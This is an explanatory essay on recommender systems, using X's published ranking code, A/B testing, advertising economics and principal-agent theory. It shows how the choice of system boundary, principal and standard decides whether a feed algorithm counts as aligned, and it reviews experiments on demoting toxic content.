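# Recommender Systems and the System Boundary: How the Same Algorithm Can Be Judged Aligned or Misaligned

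## How a recommender works and what it means to call it aligned

A recommender, or recommender system, is software that chooses and orders items for each user. Recommenders select posts on Facebook and X, videos on YouTube, films on Netflix and products on Amazon. On social media, most of them rank items by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. A recommender's operator is the company that builds, runs and adjusts it. Recommenders have become a common example in discussions of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems serve the goals people want them to serve. Writers who agree on how the software works still disagree about whether it is aligned.

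Feeds have changed since the 2000s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. At that time, a feed held posts from accounts the user had subscribed to. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person through the network. More recently, platforms have moved towards TikTok's model, in which software picks posts from anywhere on the service according to what it predicts the user will engage with. Platforms mix these designs in practice. The order of posts matters in all of them because few people reach the end of a feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

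### One feed request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually open example. On 20 January 2026 it published the code of its default feed, "For You", in a public repository named x-algorithm. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) covered the release a day later, along with a promise by X's owner, Elon Musk, to repeat it every four weeks.

According to X's documentation in the repository, each time a user opens the feed, the software first loads their recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and from a search through everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry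 and adds up the products. Posts with the largest totals become candidates. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a later version of the code, puts the candidate pool at a few thousand posts per request.

Filters remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. The remaining candidates go to a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, which X adapted from the language model Grok-1. For each candidate, the transformer estimates the probability of each of fifteen reactions by the user. These include liking the post, replying, reposting, clicking, watching the video and following the author, as well as pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The estimates for a post don't depend on the other candidates in the batch.

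A formula then combines the estimates into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

For n reactions, this is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where each p is the probability the model gives a reaction and each w is a fixed weight that sets how much that reaction counts. The weights are positive for welcome reactions and negative for muting, blocking and reporting.

The January documentation gave no values for the weights. X published them in a much larger release in August, which Hutchinson (2026) covered on the 13th in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. A TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* confirms that the release included the weights. Social Media Today listed the main ones: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for a report.

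The example below uses two posts and four of these reactions. Post A is a holiday photo from an account the user follows. Post B is an angry political claim by a stranger. The weights are X's, and the probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Probability, post A | Contribution, post A | Probability, post B | Contribution, post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
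| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| Score | | | 0.147 | | 0.283 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo (post A), yet the political post (post B) scores almost twice as high, mainly because the user is more likely to reply to it. If the predicted chance of a report on post B were a little over 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the photo would score higher. Lowering the reply weight from 5 to 1 would also reverse the order, with post A scoring 0.107 and post B 0.043 on the same predictions.

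As JOPR points out, the formula in the August code multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that this viewer will react, and it contains no count of past reactions. Readers often mistook the weights for points that a post wins or loses with each reaction. Social Media Today described them that way, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for a small probability to affect the score.

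After computing the sum, the software adjusts some posts' scores. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which stops one busy account from filling the feed. Posts by accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Post B's score falls to 0.212, which is still higher than the photo's. The software sorts the posts by adjusted score, takes the top 50, runs a final check for deleted posts, spam and violent content, and sends the user 35 posts.

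The scoring model and the formula make up the ranker. The recommender is all of the software, including the search for candidates, the filters and the final arrangement.

Nobody outside X can confirm that its servers run exactly the published code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, doubted that the January release would bring clarity, in part because the Grok model's role in setting priorities remained unclear. The general design is much less in doubt, since Narayanan describes engagement prediction as the core of almost every social media recommender.

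### Who sets the weights

The model learns its probabilities from records of what users did. Those records don't determine how many likes a reply is worth, so the operator's employees decide. In one such decision, documented in the August release, X added a bonus of 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. A likely reply to such a post now counts four times as much as an equally likely reply to any other post.

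Operators revise these numbers often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made this point about an earlier release in 2023, when Twitter had already updated its published weights once. More recent figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. By his account, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 late in the year, and the weight on a like is now 0.708. If he is right, the penalty grew relative to the weight on a copied link, which is still 20, but shrank relative to the weight on a like, from about 86 times that weight to about 79. These ratios matter more than the weights themselves, because doubling every weight would double every score without changing the order.

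Whether a new set of weights reaches all users usually depends on an A/B test, which compares two versions on random groups of users. Group A keeps the current weights and group B gets the new ones. Because the groups are random, any difference in their behavior larger than chance would explain is caused by the weights. Suppose each group has 500,000 users, and group A opens the app 3.00 times a day on average and group B 3.03 times. If daily visits have a standard deviation of 4 across users, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/500,000) = 0.008. The observed gap of 0.03 is nearly four times as large, too large to attribute to chance. If managers have chosen daily visits as their measure, all users get the new weights.

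An A/B test that measures only visits will favour weights that raise visits, even if they leave users less satisfied. A/B tests can also miss effects that reach both groups. According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. When authors adapt in this way, both groups read the less civil posts, so comparing the groups shows little or no effect.

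Training fits the model's predictions to users' behaviour. Over many rounds, testing amounts to a second layer of optimisation, which fits the weights to the company's chosen measure. This layer is part of the company's routines, outside the ranker, which is one reason it matters where an observer draws the system boundary, the line between what they are judging and its surroundings.

### How engagement becomes revenue

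Most large social platforms are free to use and live mainly on advertising. Sol Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, explains the commercial logic: engaging posts keep people logged in, so they see more advertisements and leave behind more data for targeting them. A simplified formula for the income is

daily revenue = users × posts seen per user × advertisements per post × price per advertisement seen

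A hypothetical platform has 50 million daily users who each see 100 posts a day. It shows one advertisement for every ten posts and earns half a US cent for each advertisement seen, so it takes in $2.5 million a day. If the 1% rise in visits from the test above brings a 1% rise in posts seen, the platform earns another $25,000 a day from the new weights, or about $9 million a year. A company therefore has a financial reason to make changes too small for any single user to notice. The targeting data adds further revenue, because advertisers pay more to reach people likely to respond.

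Revenue can shape X's feed through the choice of weights and the placement of advertisements, even though none of the fifteen predictions on X's January list concerns money. In the May 2026 version of the repository, X added a module that inserts advertisements into the feed. JOPR found that in the August code, the software inserts them after ranking and may move ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside content it classes as safe for brands.

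### Principal, agent, proxy and alignment

Economists call a person who hands over a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Their interests rarely match completely. An estate agent on a 2% commission earns £200 from an extra £10,000 on the price of a house, while the seller gains £9,800, so the agent has much less reason than the seller to hold out for a better offer. In discussions of AI, the agent is a piece of software and the principal is the person or group whose goals it should serve.

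A recommender can fail a principal even though it earns no commission, because its builders have to give it something to measure. A company may want income, loyal customers and perhaps a healthy public debate, but none of these helps the software decide which post to show one person at one moment. Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. He sees its great advantage as the feedback that every post in the feed provides. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what someone really wants.

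A proxy can stop tracking the goal it stands for. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Uploaders responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails, which made clicks a worse sign of interest. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which counts a video that someone abandons after a minute as one minute. This fixed a fault in the old proxy, but watch time is also a proxy, since people can regret an hour they spent watching. Netflix first tried to predict the star ratings that users would give to films, and later adopted a more complex approach.

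Alignment is a relation between a system and someone it serves, so calling a recommender aligned is incomplete unless we specify the system, the principal it serves, and the standard for what counts as serving that principal. For example, one could claim that X's ranker serves X, judged by advertising income, or that it serves the person scrolling, judged by how they would have liked to spend the evening. X's financial accounts can show whether the first claim is true, but not the second. Because alignment depends on the principal, some writers distinguish direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with the goals of everyone affected.

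Suppose the new weights from the A/B test have shipped. The model's predictions are accurate and revenue is up by 1%. In a survey a month later, many users say they regret the extra time they spent on the app. Given the same code and survey, an engineer at the company calls the recommender aligned because it does what the company built it to do, and a critic calls it misaligned. The critic could cite *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which applies that word to X's feed.

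## How the verdict changes with the system and the principal

The engineer and the critic can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts because they have chosen a different system S, principal P, or standard. The standard ranks the possible results from best to worst for P.

S is aligned with P, by the chosen standard, if S chooses the option that the standard ranks first. Write O for the set of options, x for the option S chooses and u(y) for the value of an option y to P. Then S is aligned when

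u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in O

If two options tie for first place, either counts as aligned. The options are only the feeds that the operator could have delivered, so a recommender is not misaligned just because someone can imagine a better feed. The definition only classifies a recommender as aligned or misaligned. The severity of a misalignment is the value of the best option minus u(x).

When results are uncertain, u is an expected value, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) applies this rule to a recommender and its user as two separate agents. The recommender's values reflect its developer's aims, and the user has their own values. The two are in effect collaborating if their values favour the same item and competing if they don't.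 When they compete, the recommender is aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) extends this possibility to AI systems in general.

The standard can change the verdict too. Burr and colleagues observe that technical papers often treat "relevance for the user" and the click-through rate, the chance that a user clicks on a recommended link, as the same quantity. These are two standards for the same principal, the user. A ranker that maximises clicks serves its users by definition if the standard is clicks, but it may not if the standard is what users gain from the things they click on.

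### One choice, judged for four principals

In this example, with invented numbers, a company can rank its feed in two ways. Ranking E, which its recommender uses, orders posts by predicted engagement. Ranking V orders them by how much users later say they valued similar posts. Each number is a gain or loss over a month, in millions of dollars, compared with a chronological feed. E brings the company 18, but costs users 4 and outsiders 3. Outsiders are people who don't use the service but live with its effects, for instance on elections. V brings the company 7 and users 5, and leaves outsiders no better or worse off.

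| Principal | Value of E | Value of V | E minus V | Verdict on the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 18 | 7 | +11 | Aligned |
| Users | −4 | +5 | −9 | Misaligned |
| Company and users | 14 | 12 | +2 | Aligned |
| Company, users and outsiders | 11 | 12 | −1 | Misaligned |

Counting more people can move the verdict in either direction. Starting from the company, adding users cuts E's lead from 11 to 2, and adding outsiders takes away another 3, which puts V ahead. Starting from users, who are 9 worse off under E than under V, adding the company moves the verdict from V to E. The "company and users" row also shows that a recommender can be aligned with a group while a large part of that group loses by it, since the company's gain of 11 outweighs the users' loss of 9.

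Adding up gains and losses across people assumes that one scale can measure them all, that a dollar's worth of benefit counts the same whoever receives it, and that one party's gain can make up for another's loss. Small changes to these assumptions can alter the results. If users' gains and losses count a quarter more than the company's, the company and users together get 13 from E and 13.25 from V, so the recommender is misaligned with them. If outsiders' gains and losses count only half as much, the total for everyone is 12.5 from E and 12 from V.

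The sum also does not require the company to share its gain. The company could pay users 9 to make them as well off under E as under V, and it would keep 9, which is more than the 7 it gets from V. Without the payment, users are 9 worse off under E. To compensate outsiders as well, the company would have to pay 12 in total, more than the 11 it gains by choosing E.

There are other ways to combine people's interests. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, describes two that economists use. A utilitarian welfare function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. A Rawlsian or "maximin" function looks only at the worst-off member. Suppose, for simplicity, that each group counts as one member and that the numbers in the table measure how well off it is. For the company and users together, the worst-off member gets −4 under E and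 +5 under V, so maximin ranks V first and the recommender is misaligned. Only the rule for combining gains has changed, and that rule is part of the standard whenever the principal is a group.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) counts conflicts instead of adding gains. It defines misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population of people and AI systems have incompatible goals in some problem area. Two members can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. Suppose the company wants E, users and outsiders want V, and each group counts as one member. Two of the three pairs conflict, so the score is 2/3. The score changes greatly if users are counted individually. In a population of one company and 99 users, 99 of the 4,950 pairs conflict and the score is only 0.02, yet the company, the one member that doesn't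 want V, runs the feed. The score can therefore be low even when almost nobody wants the feed they get, because in this simple form the measure describes how divided a population is and ignores whose goals prevail.

### Changing the principal and moving the boundary

All four rows of the table concern the same recommender and feed. The verdict reverses between the company's row and the users' row because the principal is different.

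The verdict can also flip while the principal stays the same. Suppose the principal is still users, judged by their gains and losses, and they now have a filter, a program on their devices that reorders E's feed or removes posts before they see it. Suppose also that the filtered feed is worth +5 to them and no available feed is worth more. The ranker alone is still misaligned with users, because it delivers a feed worth −4 when it could have delivered one worth +5. The ranker and the filter, taken as one system, are aligned with them. Both verdicts hold while the filter is installed, and they differ only in the system boundary. Comparing users' lives before and after they install the filter would not isolate the effect of the boundary, because the feed they see would change as well.

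The comparison works only if each system is judged by the feed it outputs. If the ranker were judged by what users finally see, the filter would improve the ranker's verdict too, and a company could get credit for a filter that people installed to undo its work. Moving the boundary changes the verdict only if the added part changes the feed. For example, including the company's accounts department in the system would leave users with the same feed, still worth −4.

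Filters of this kind exist, at least as research software. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) builds one on top of a recommender that the user cannot alter. It starts from the ten recommendations on an item's page. A language model picks a promising one, opens its page in the background and adds the recommendations there to the list. After eight such steps, the model chooses the ten items that best fit the user's request. Sato tested the filter on public data sets, with a standard algorithm standing in for the platform's and 100 users for each task. When the request was for five films from before 1990 and five later ones, the standard algorithm never met it, while the filter did 68% of the time. For household goods, with a request for five cheap and five expensive products, the filter raised the success rate from 16% to 64%. The combined system thus met a stated request more often than the platform's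 recommender did alone, though this doesn't show that people were happier with the results.

The same tests included iAgent, a language-model tool that *InstructAgent* (2025) presents as a protective shield between users and platforms. It did no better than the platform on any task because it only reorders the items it receives, so it cannot turn a list of ten new films into five new and five old. Unless a filter can search for other items, it can improve the verdict for users only as far as the platform's selection allows. Sometimes there may be nothing to improve. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) describes an agent that has access to the user's history on other services and decides whether to revise or keep the platform's ranking. When it keeps the ranking, the narrow and the wide system deliver the same list, so users have no reason to judge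 them differently.

A filter can also make things worse by some standards. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could change their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. Over six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a control group kept the platforms' own rankings, while the others received one of five alternatives that favoured constructive or informative posts. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a small effect. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. If reported experience is the standard, the platforms' rankers served users slightly better without the extension. The researchers chose the alternative rankings,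 so the extension, unlike the filter in the invented example, was not the users' own.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that a personal agent can sound as if it works for the user while someone else still decides which items it considers, which sources it consults and what it discloses about the user. They say users must at least be able to see which sources the agent consulted, limit what it discloses and override its policies. Without such control, including the agent in the system mostly adds another part that the company runs.

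The same boundary problem arises beyond recommenders. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something has agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, depends on a frame of reference the observer must choose. One part of the frame is the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world, depending on the activity. In machine learning, the boundary of a learning program might include a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the program's best possible strategy.

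*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection has less force against alignment verdicts, because alignment is already a relation between a system and a principal. Once the three inputs are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether V would have been better than E for the principal, so two people who give opposite verdicts on the same inputs cannot both be right.

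### Why the two usually move together

People who move the boundary tend to change the principal as well, often without noticing. They tend to treat whoever is left outside the system as the principal. If the system is the ranker, the company is outside it and sets its weights, so it seems natural to ask whether the ranker does what the company wants. If the system is the ranker and the company together, the users are outside as customers, and the question becomes whether the business serves them. If the system includes the users too, the people left outside are the wider public.

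In the invented example, these three pairings give an aligned ranker (18 against 7 for the company), a misaligned business (−4 against 5 for users) and a misaligned platform (−3 against 0 for outsiders). All three systems deliver ranking E, so the verdicts differ because the principal changes, not because the boundary does. Judged for users, the ranker alone scores −4 against 5, the same as the ranker and company together.

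The habit of placing the principal outside the system probably comes from the ordinary idea of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to somebody else. But being outside the system doesn't make someone its principal. Users are outside the ranker too, and Burr and colleagues model them as part of the surroundings that the software tries to steer. A principal can also be part of the system. The members of a housing cooperative, for example, run it together, and it is supposed to serve them.

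When two people disagree about a recommender, changing one input at a time helps identify why. If the engineer is judging the ranker and the critic is judging the whole platform, we can ask the engineer whether the ranker alone serves users by the critic's standard. If the engineer says no, their disagreement comes from considering different principals, and perhaps different standards, rather than from where they draw the boundary.

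### Direct and social alignment

Two possible principals are the operator and society. Korinek and Balwit call alignment with the operator direct alignment and alignment with society social alignment. A system can be directly aligned regardless of how it affects other people, while social alignment takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. The two differ mainly because of externalities, which Korinek and Balwit define as effects on others who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. The two would coincide if society itself ran the system and had a clear preference on every question.

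Delegation to an AI system can be divided into three steps, each of which can fail. The principal has to work out what goal to pursue and convey it to the system, and the system has to turn it into the right actions. A company that runs a recommender might fail at the first step by deciding that it wants only engagement when it also cares about its reputation. It might fail at the second by choosing weights that don't express what it wants. The third step could fail even with the right goal and weights, if the model mispredicts how users will react.

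In one of Korinek and Balwit's cases, Ted develops a program to screen job applications. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program relies on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and reproduces the bias in past hiring decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Korinek and Balwit place the failure at the third step. It could also belong to the second, because leaving race out of the data is a poor way to convey "do not discriminate", and they accept that the steps cannot be cleanly separated.

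In their other main case, Mark develops a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation and does not change course. They call this a failure of social alignment because the system achieved the goal Mark gave it but did great harm to society. They then vary the story so that Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The same model with the same effects is now a failure of direct alignment, because Mark set too narrow a goal at the first step. By their definitions, the model is also still socially misaligned, because his dismay does not reduce the harm to society.

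The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose the company in the invented example wants E, but an employee installs V by mistake. The company earns 7 instead of 18, so the recommender is directly misaligned. The total gain for everyone is 12 instead of 11, so the recommender is socially aligned if we judge by summed gains.

Whether direct alignment has failed depends on Mark's attitude, so outsiders may be unable to tell from the feed alone. Korinek had applied an earlier version of the distinction to Facebook in 2021, in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, where he called the two kinds direct and social control. In March 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines, but the platform became a source of widespread misinformation. Korinek counts this as a failure of direct control. His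 examples of failed social control include Instagram, which the company's internal research had linked to body-image problems among teenage girls, a problem the company did not adequately address. Facebook's 2018 change to the feed is harder to classify. The company said it wanted more "meaningful social interaction", but the result was more outrage. If its managers meant what they said, direct alignment failed. If they mainly wanted activity and could accept the outrage, direct alignment held and social alignment failed. Evidence about their aims has to come from inside the company, and in this case much of it came from a whistleblower, Frances Haugen.

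Judging social alignment also requires a ranking of options for society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit point out that majority votes can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 how general the problem is. They therefore settle for a partial ordering, which ranks options only where people generally agree and offers no guidance where they disagree. A system is socially misaligned if its choice contradicts that ranking.

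On this test, the verdict on the invented recommender depends on how much agreement is required. The company prefers E, while users and outsiders prefer V. If everyone has to agree, society has no ranking of E and V, so the recommender violates no social preference by using E. If near-universal agreement is enough, the company's owners are probably too few to prevent society from ranking V above E, which would make the recommender socially misaligned. The verdict on Mark's model likewise depends on the assumption that most people would rather have less engagement than more polarisation. That is plausible, but the story doesn't establish it.

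The distinction between direct and social alignment has no separate category for users. If the invented example had no outsiders, E would be directly aligned, by 18 to 7, and socially aligned on summed gains, by 14 to 12, although users would still be 9 worse off than under V. Korinek and Balwit do, however, describe spheres of social alignment that range from a community or a corporation to a country and the whole world, and a system can be aligned in one sphere while it harms people outside it. In one of their examples, an AI system serves a corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers at the expense of a competitor.

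Their distinction thus varies the principal. The standard also shifts a little, from the operator's goals to a society's goals that take account of welfare. The system is the AI throughout, and the operator remains outside it. In the story where Mark learns about the polarisation and carries on, the most obvious complaint is about Mark, and judging him together with his model would mean moving the boundary to include him.

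## The company: served by its recommender, and judged together with it

Like Mark, a company can figure in an alignment verdict either as the principal its model is supposed to serve or as part of the system being judged. When the company is the principal, the verdict is usually favourable. Its engineers built the recommender to raise engagement, and engagement brings in advertising money, so the recommender seems to serve the company even when it fails everyone else. This reasoning is weak because the company wants engagement for the sake of income over many years, but tunes its recommender with tests that often last only weeks.

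### Engagement as the company's proxy

Suppose a company earns $1 a month from each user and loses 2% of its users every month. It treats income a month away as worth 99% of income today. A user is then worth

1 + (0.99 × 0.98) + (0.99 × 0.98)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9702) = $33.56

New weights raise engagement by 1%, and monthly income per user rises with it by the same amount. They also tire some people of the app, so the monthly loss of users rises from 2% to 2.1%. A user is now worth 1.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.979) = $32.80, about 2% less than before. Yet in each of the first ten months, the company earns more from the same group of users than it would have with the old weights.

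A one-month A/B test that compares income would favour the new weights. Managers could catch the problem if they also compared the share of users who leave in each group. With 500,000 users per group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03 percentage points, and the true difference is 0.1. The recommender with the new weights is aligned with the company if the standard is this month's income, but misaligned if the standard is the long-run value of its users.

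Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described such a trade when he announced the 2018 change to the feed. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the change would still be good for the business over the long term. A company may also change a product for the sake of its reputation. Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts and found that this did not improve teenagers' experience. It released the feature anyway, and leaked internal messages show that executives expected parents and the press to take it as a sign that Instagram cared.

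### A model of the gap between engagement and utility

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, built a mathematical model of how far engagement and users' interests can diverge. On each visit, a platform recommends two items, and the user picks one or leaves. Items are either popular or niche. In the version used for the figures below, everyone gives popular items a base value of 1. A share p of users are fans of niche items and value them at (1 − p)/p, while everyone else values them at −1. If 1% of users are fans, a fan values niche items at 99, and the average value of niche items across all users is 0, the same as leaving. The model adds a random amount to each value, so people don't always pick the type they generally prefer. The platform sees what users pick but not how much they value it.

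For two items with base values a and b, the model gives

chance that the user picks an item = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

user's expected utility = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

With two popular items, the user picks something 84.5% of the time and gets a utility of 1.86. If one of the items is niche, someone who is not a fan picks something only 75.5% of the time and gets a utility of 1.41, while a fan picks something almost every time and gets about 99. Engagement doesn't reflect most of the fan's gain, because every pick counts the same however much the user values the item, so a fan's engagement can rise only from 84.5% to 100%.

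Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform gets the most engagement by never showing those items, so it never finds out who the fans are. Their alternative policy starts by showing everyone one popular and one niche item, then switches to popular items alone once a user's choices suggest that they are not a fan. When fans are rare and very keen, the policy switches after the first visit in which the user doesn't pick the niche item. Users who are not fans pick it 9% of the time, so they see it for 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.1, visits on average.

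The cost of the trial depends on the platform's patience. The discount factor is the weight it gives to the next visit relative to this one. At 0 it cares only about the present visit, and at 0.999 it cares about the next visit 99.9% as much. Compared with showing only popular items, the alternative policy has these effects when p is close to zero:

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
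|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The trial happens only once, so the engagement lost to it shrinks when averaged over all later visits. The gain in utility lasts because fans keep seeing items they love. In the bottom row, maximising engagement gives the platform 0.011% more engagement but leaves users with about a third less utility than they could have had.

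Even that small conflict can disappear if the platform gives enough weight to future engagement. With p fixed at 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, the same formulas show that the trial loses about 0.10 picks per user, while the fans it finds add about 0.16. The policy that is better for users then also produces more engagement. In this model, the conflict between company and users comes from the company's impatience as much as from its choice to measure engagement.

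The 53.7% rise in utility depends on adding up utility across people and on enormous gains for a tiny group, the fans. Everyone else is slightly worse off for a visit or so. Besbes and colleagues also ran numerical tests with less extreme tastes, on a platform that does not know the values in advance. The platform mixes both types for a fixed number of visits, then shows only the type the user picked more often. When few users liked niche items, a very patient platform again lost little engagement and its users gained a good deal.

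The model assumes a single niche type, users who never tire of an item type, and tastes that never change. Besbes and colleagues list these three limits as topics for later work. The model also assumes that people return equally often whatever the platform shows them. Relaxing that assumption would probably help the alternative policy, since Besbes and colleagues cite research in which diverse recommendations kept users for longer. In the bottom row of the table, one extra visit in about 9,000 would make up for the lost engagement.

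### What platforms lose when they demote harmful posts

In the model, the only problem with popular items is that some people find them dull. Public criticism of recommenders is mostly about hostile or misleading posts, and the evidence on these comes from inside Facebook and from field experiments.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article published in November 2020, describes a series of internal Facebook experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and posts that reached many people were more likely to be called bad. Employees trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. In early tests, users saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. The company calls this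 measure sessions, and its executives watch it closely. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first version did, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the milder version.

Roose and colleagues gave no figure for the drop in sessions, so the episode does not show how much engagement the company was unwilling to lose. Facebook's spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority to make decisions.

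Documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 are consistent with the newspaper's account. One records that Zuckerberg did not want to broadly apply a proposal to protect public debate, and that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material trade-off with MSI". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was then the company's main engagement measure. Across the leaked files, managers often rejected or weakened proposals from civic integrity staff when those proposals might reduce engagement. The files cover one company around 2020, were made public by a critic, and may over-represent the disputes that staff lost.

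Researchers outside the companies have since tested the trade-off directly. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them. It hid any text that a model predicted more than 30% of human raters would call toxic. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies in the browser and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

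The group with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9.2%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. A combined index of engagement across the three platforms fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. The researchers first circulated these results in December 2022, so the behaviour they measured predates the current versions of all three feeds. In a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

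A much larger experiment tested a cruder change, and the platform lost more. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts in a trial with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and use of the platform by 35%. For every rupee of advertising income the platform lost, the average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts. Users who kept the ranked feed saw 19 a month. The users who had seen the fewest toxic posts before the trial saw more of them under random delivery. Most of the 35% fall in use probably came from abandoning personalisation altogether. A company that wanted fewer toxic posts could demote them and keep personalising the rest.

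In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two trials of filtering on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. They found no significant change in visits, advertisements viewed or the amount people wrote in either trial. A 2022 trial hid comments only after a member had reported them, which cut views of offensive comments by just 12%. The other trial, which began in November 2023, scored posts and comments automatically as soon as members wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

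The results from Nextdoor are compatible with those from the browser extension. Nextdoor members saw little offensive content even without the filter. In the 2022 trial, people without it viewed about 360 comments in 30 days, of which other members had reported about two. The trials could also have missed a 1% or 2% loss in advertisements seen, which would matter to a large platform. Grüning and Katsaros put the smallest effect they could reliably detect at 0.02 standard deviations. Because people differ so much in how many advertisements they see, this is about three advertisements on an average of 62, or about 5%.

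Users may not mind a calmer feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky in which two alternatives to engagement ranking exposed people to less contentious content while their experience of the platform stayed positive. One of the alternatives showed the newest posts first. A company could still lose income if users enjoyed its feed just as much but spent less time on it and so saw fewer ads.

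The experiments suggest that the company's loss depends on how much a change removes and how bluntly. Mild demotion, as in the version Facebook approved, can be done without a detectable loss. Removing most toxic posts from feeds that contain many of them probably reduces engagement somewhat. None of the trials ran long enough to show whether a platform would recover the loss over several years, so they support the usual verdict only if the standard is short-run engagement.

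### The company and the ranker as one loop

The Facebook episode also shows why someone might judge the company and its ranker together. Managers choose a measure, such as sessions per user, and A/B tests fit the ranker's weights to it. Together, the company and the ranker therefore select feeds that raise that measure, even though it appears nowhere in the ranker's code. People then react to the new feed, engineers train the next version of the model on those reactions, and the next test starts from there.

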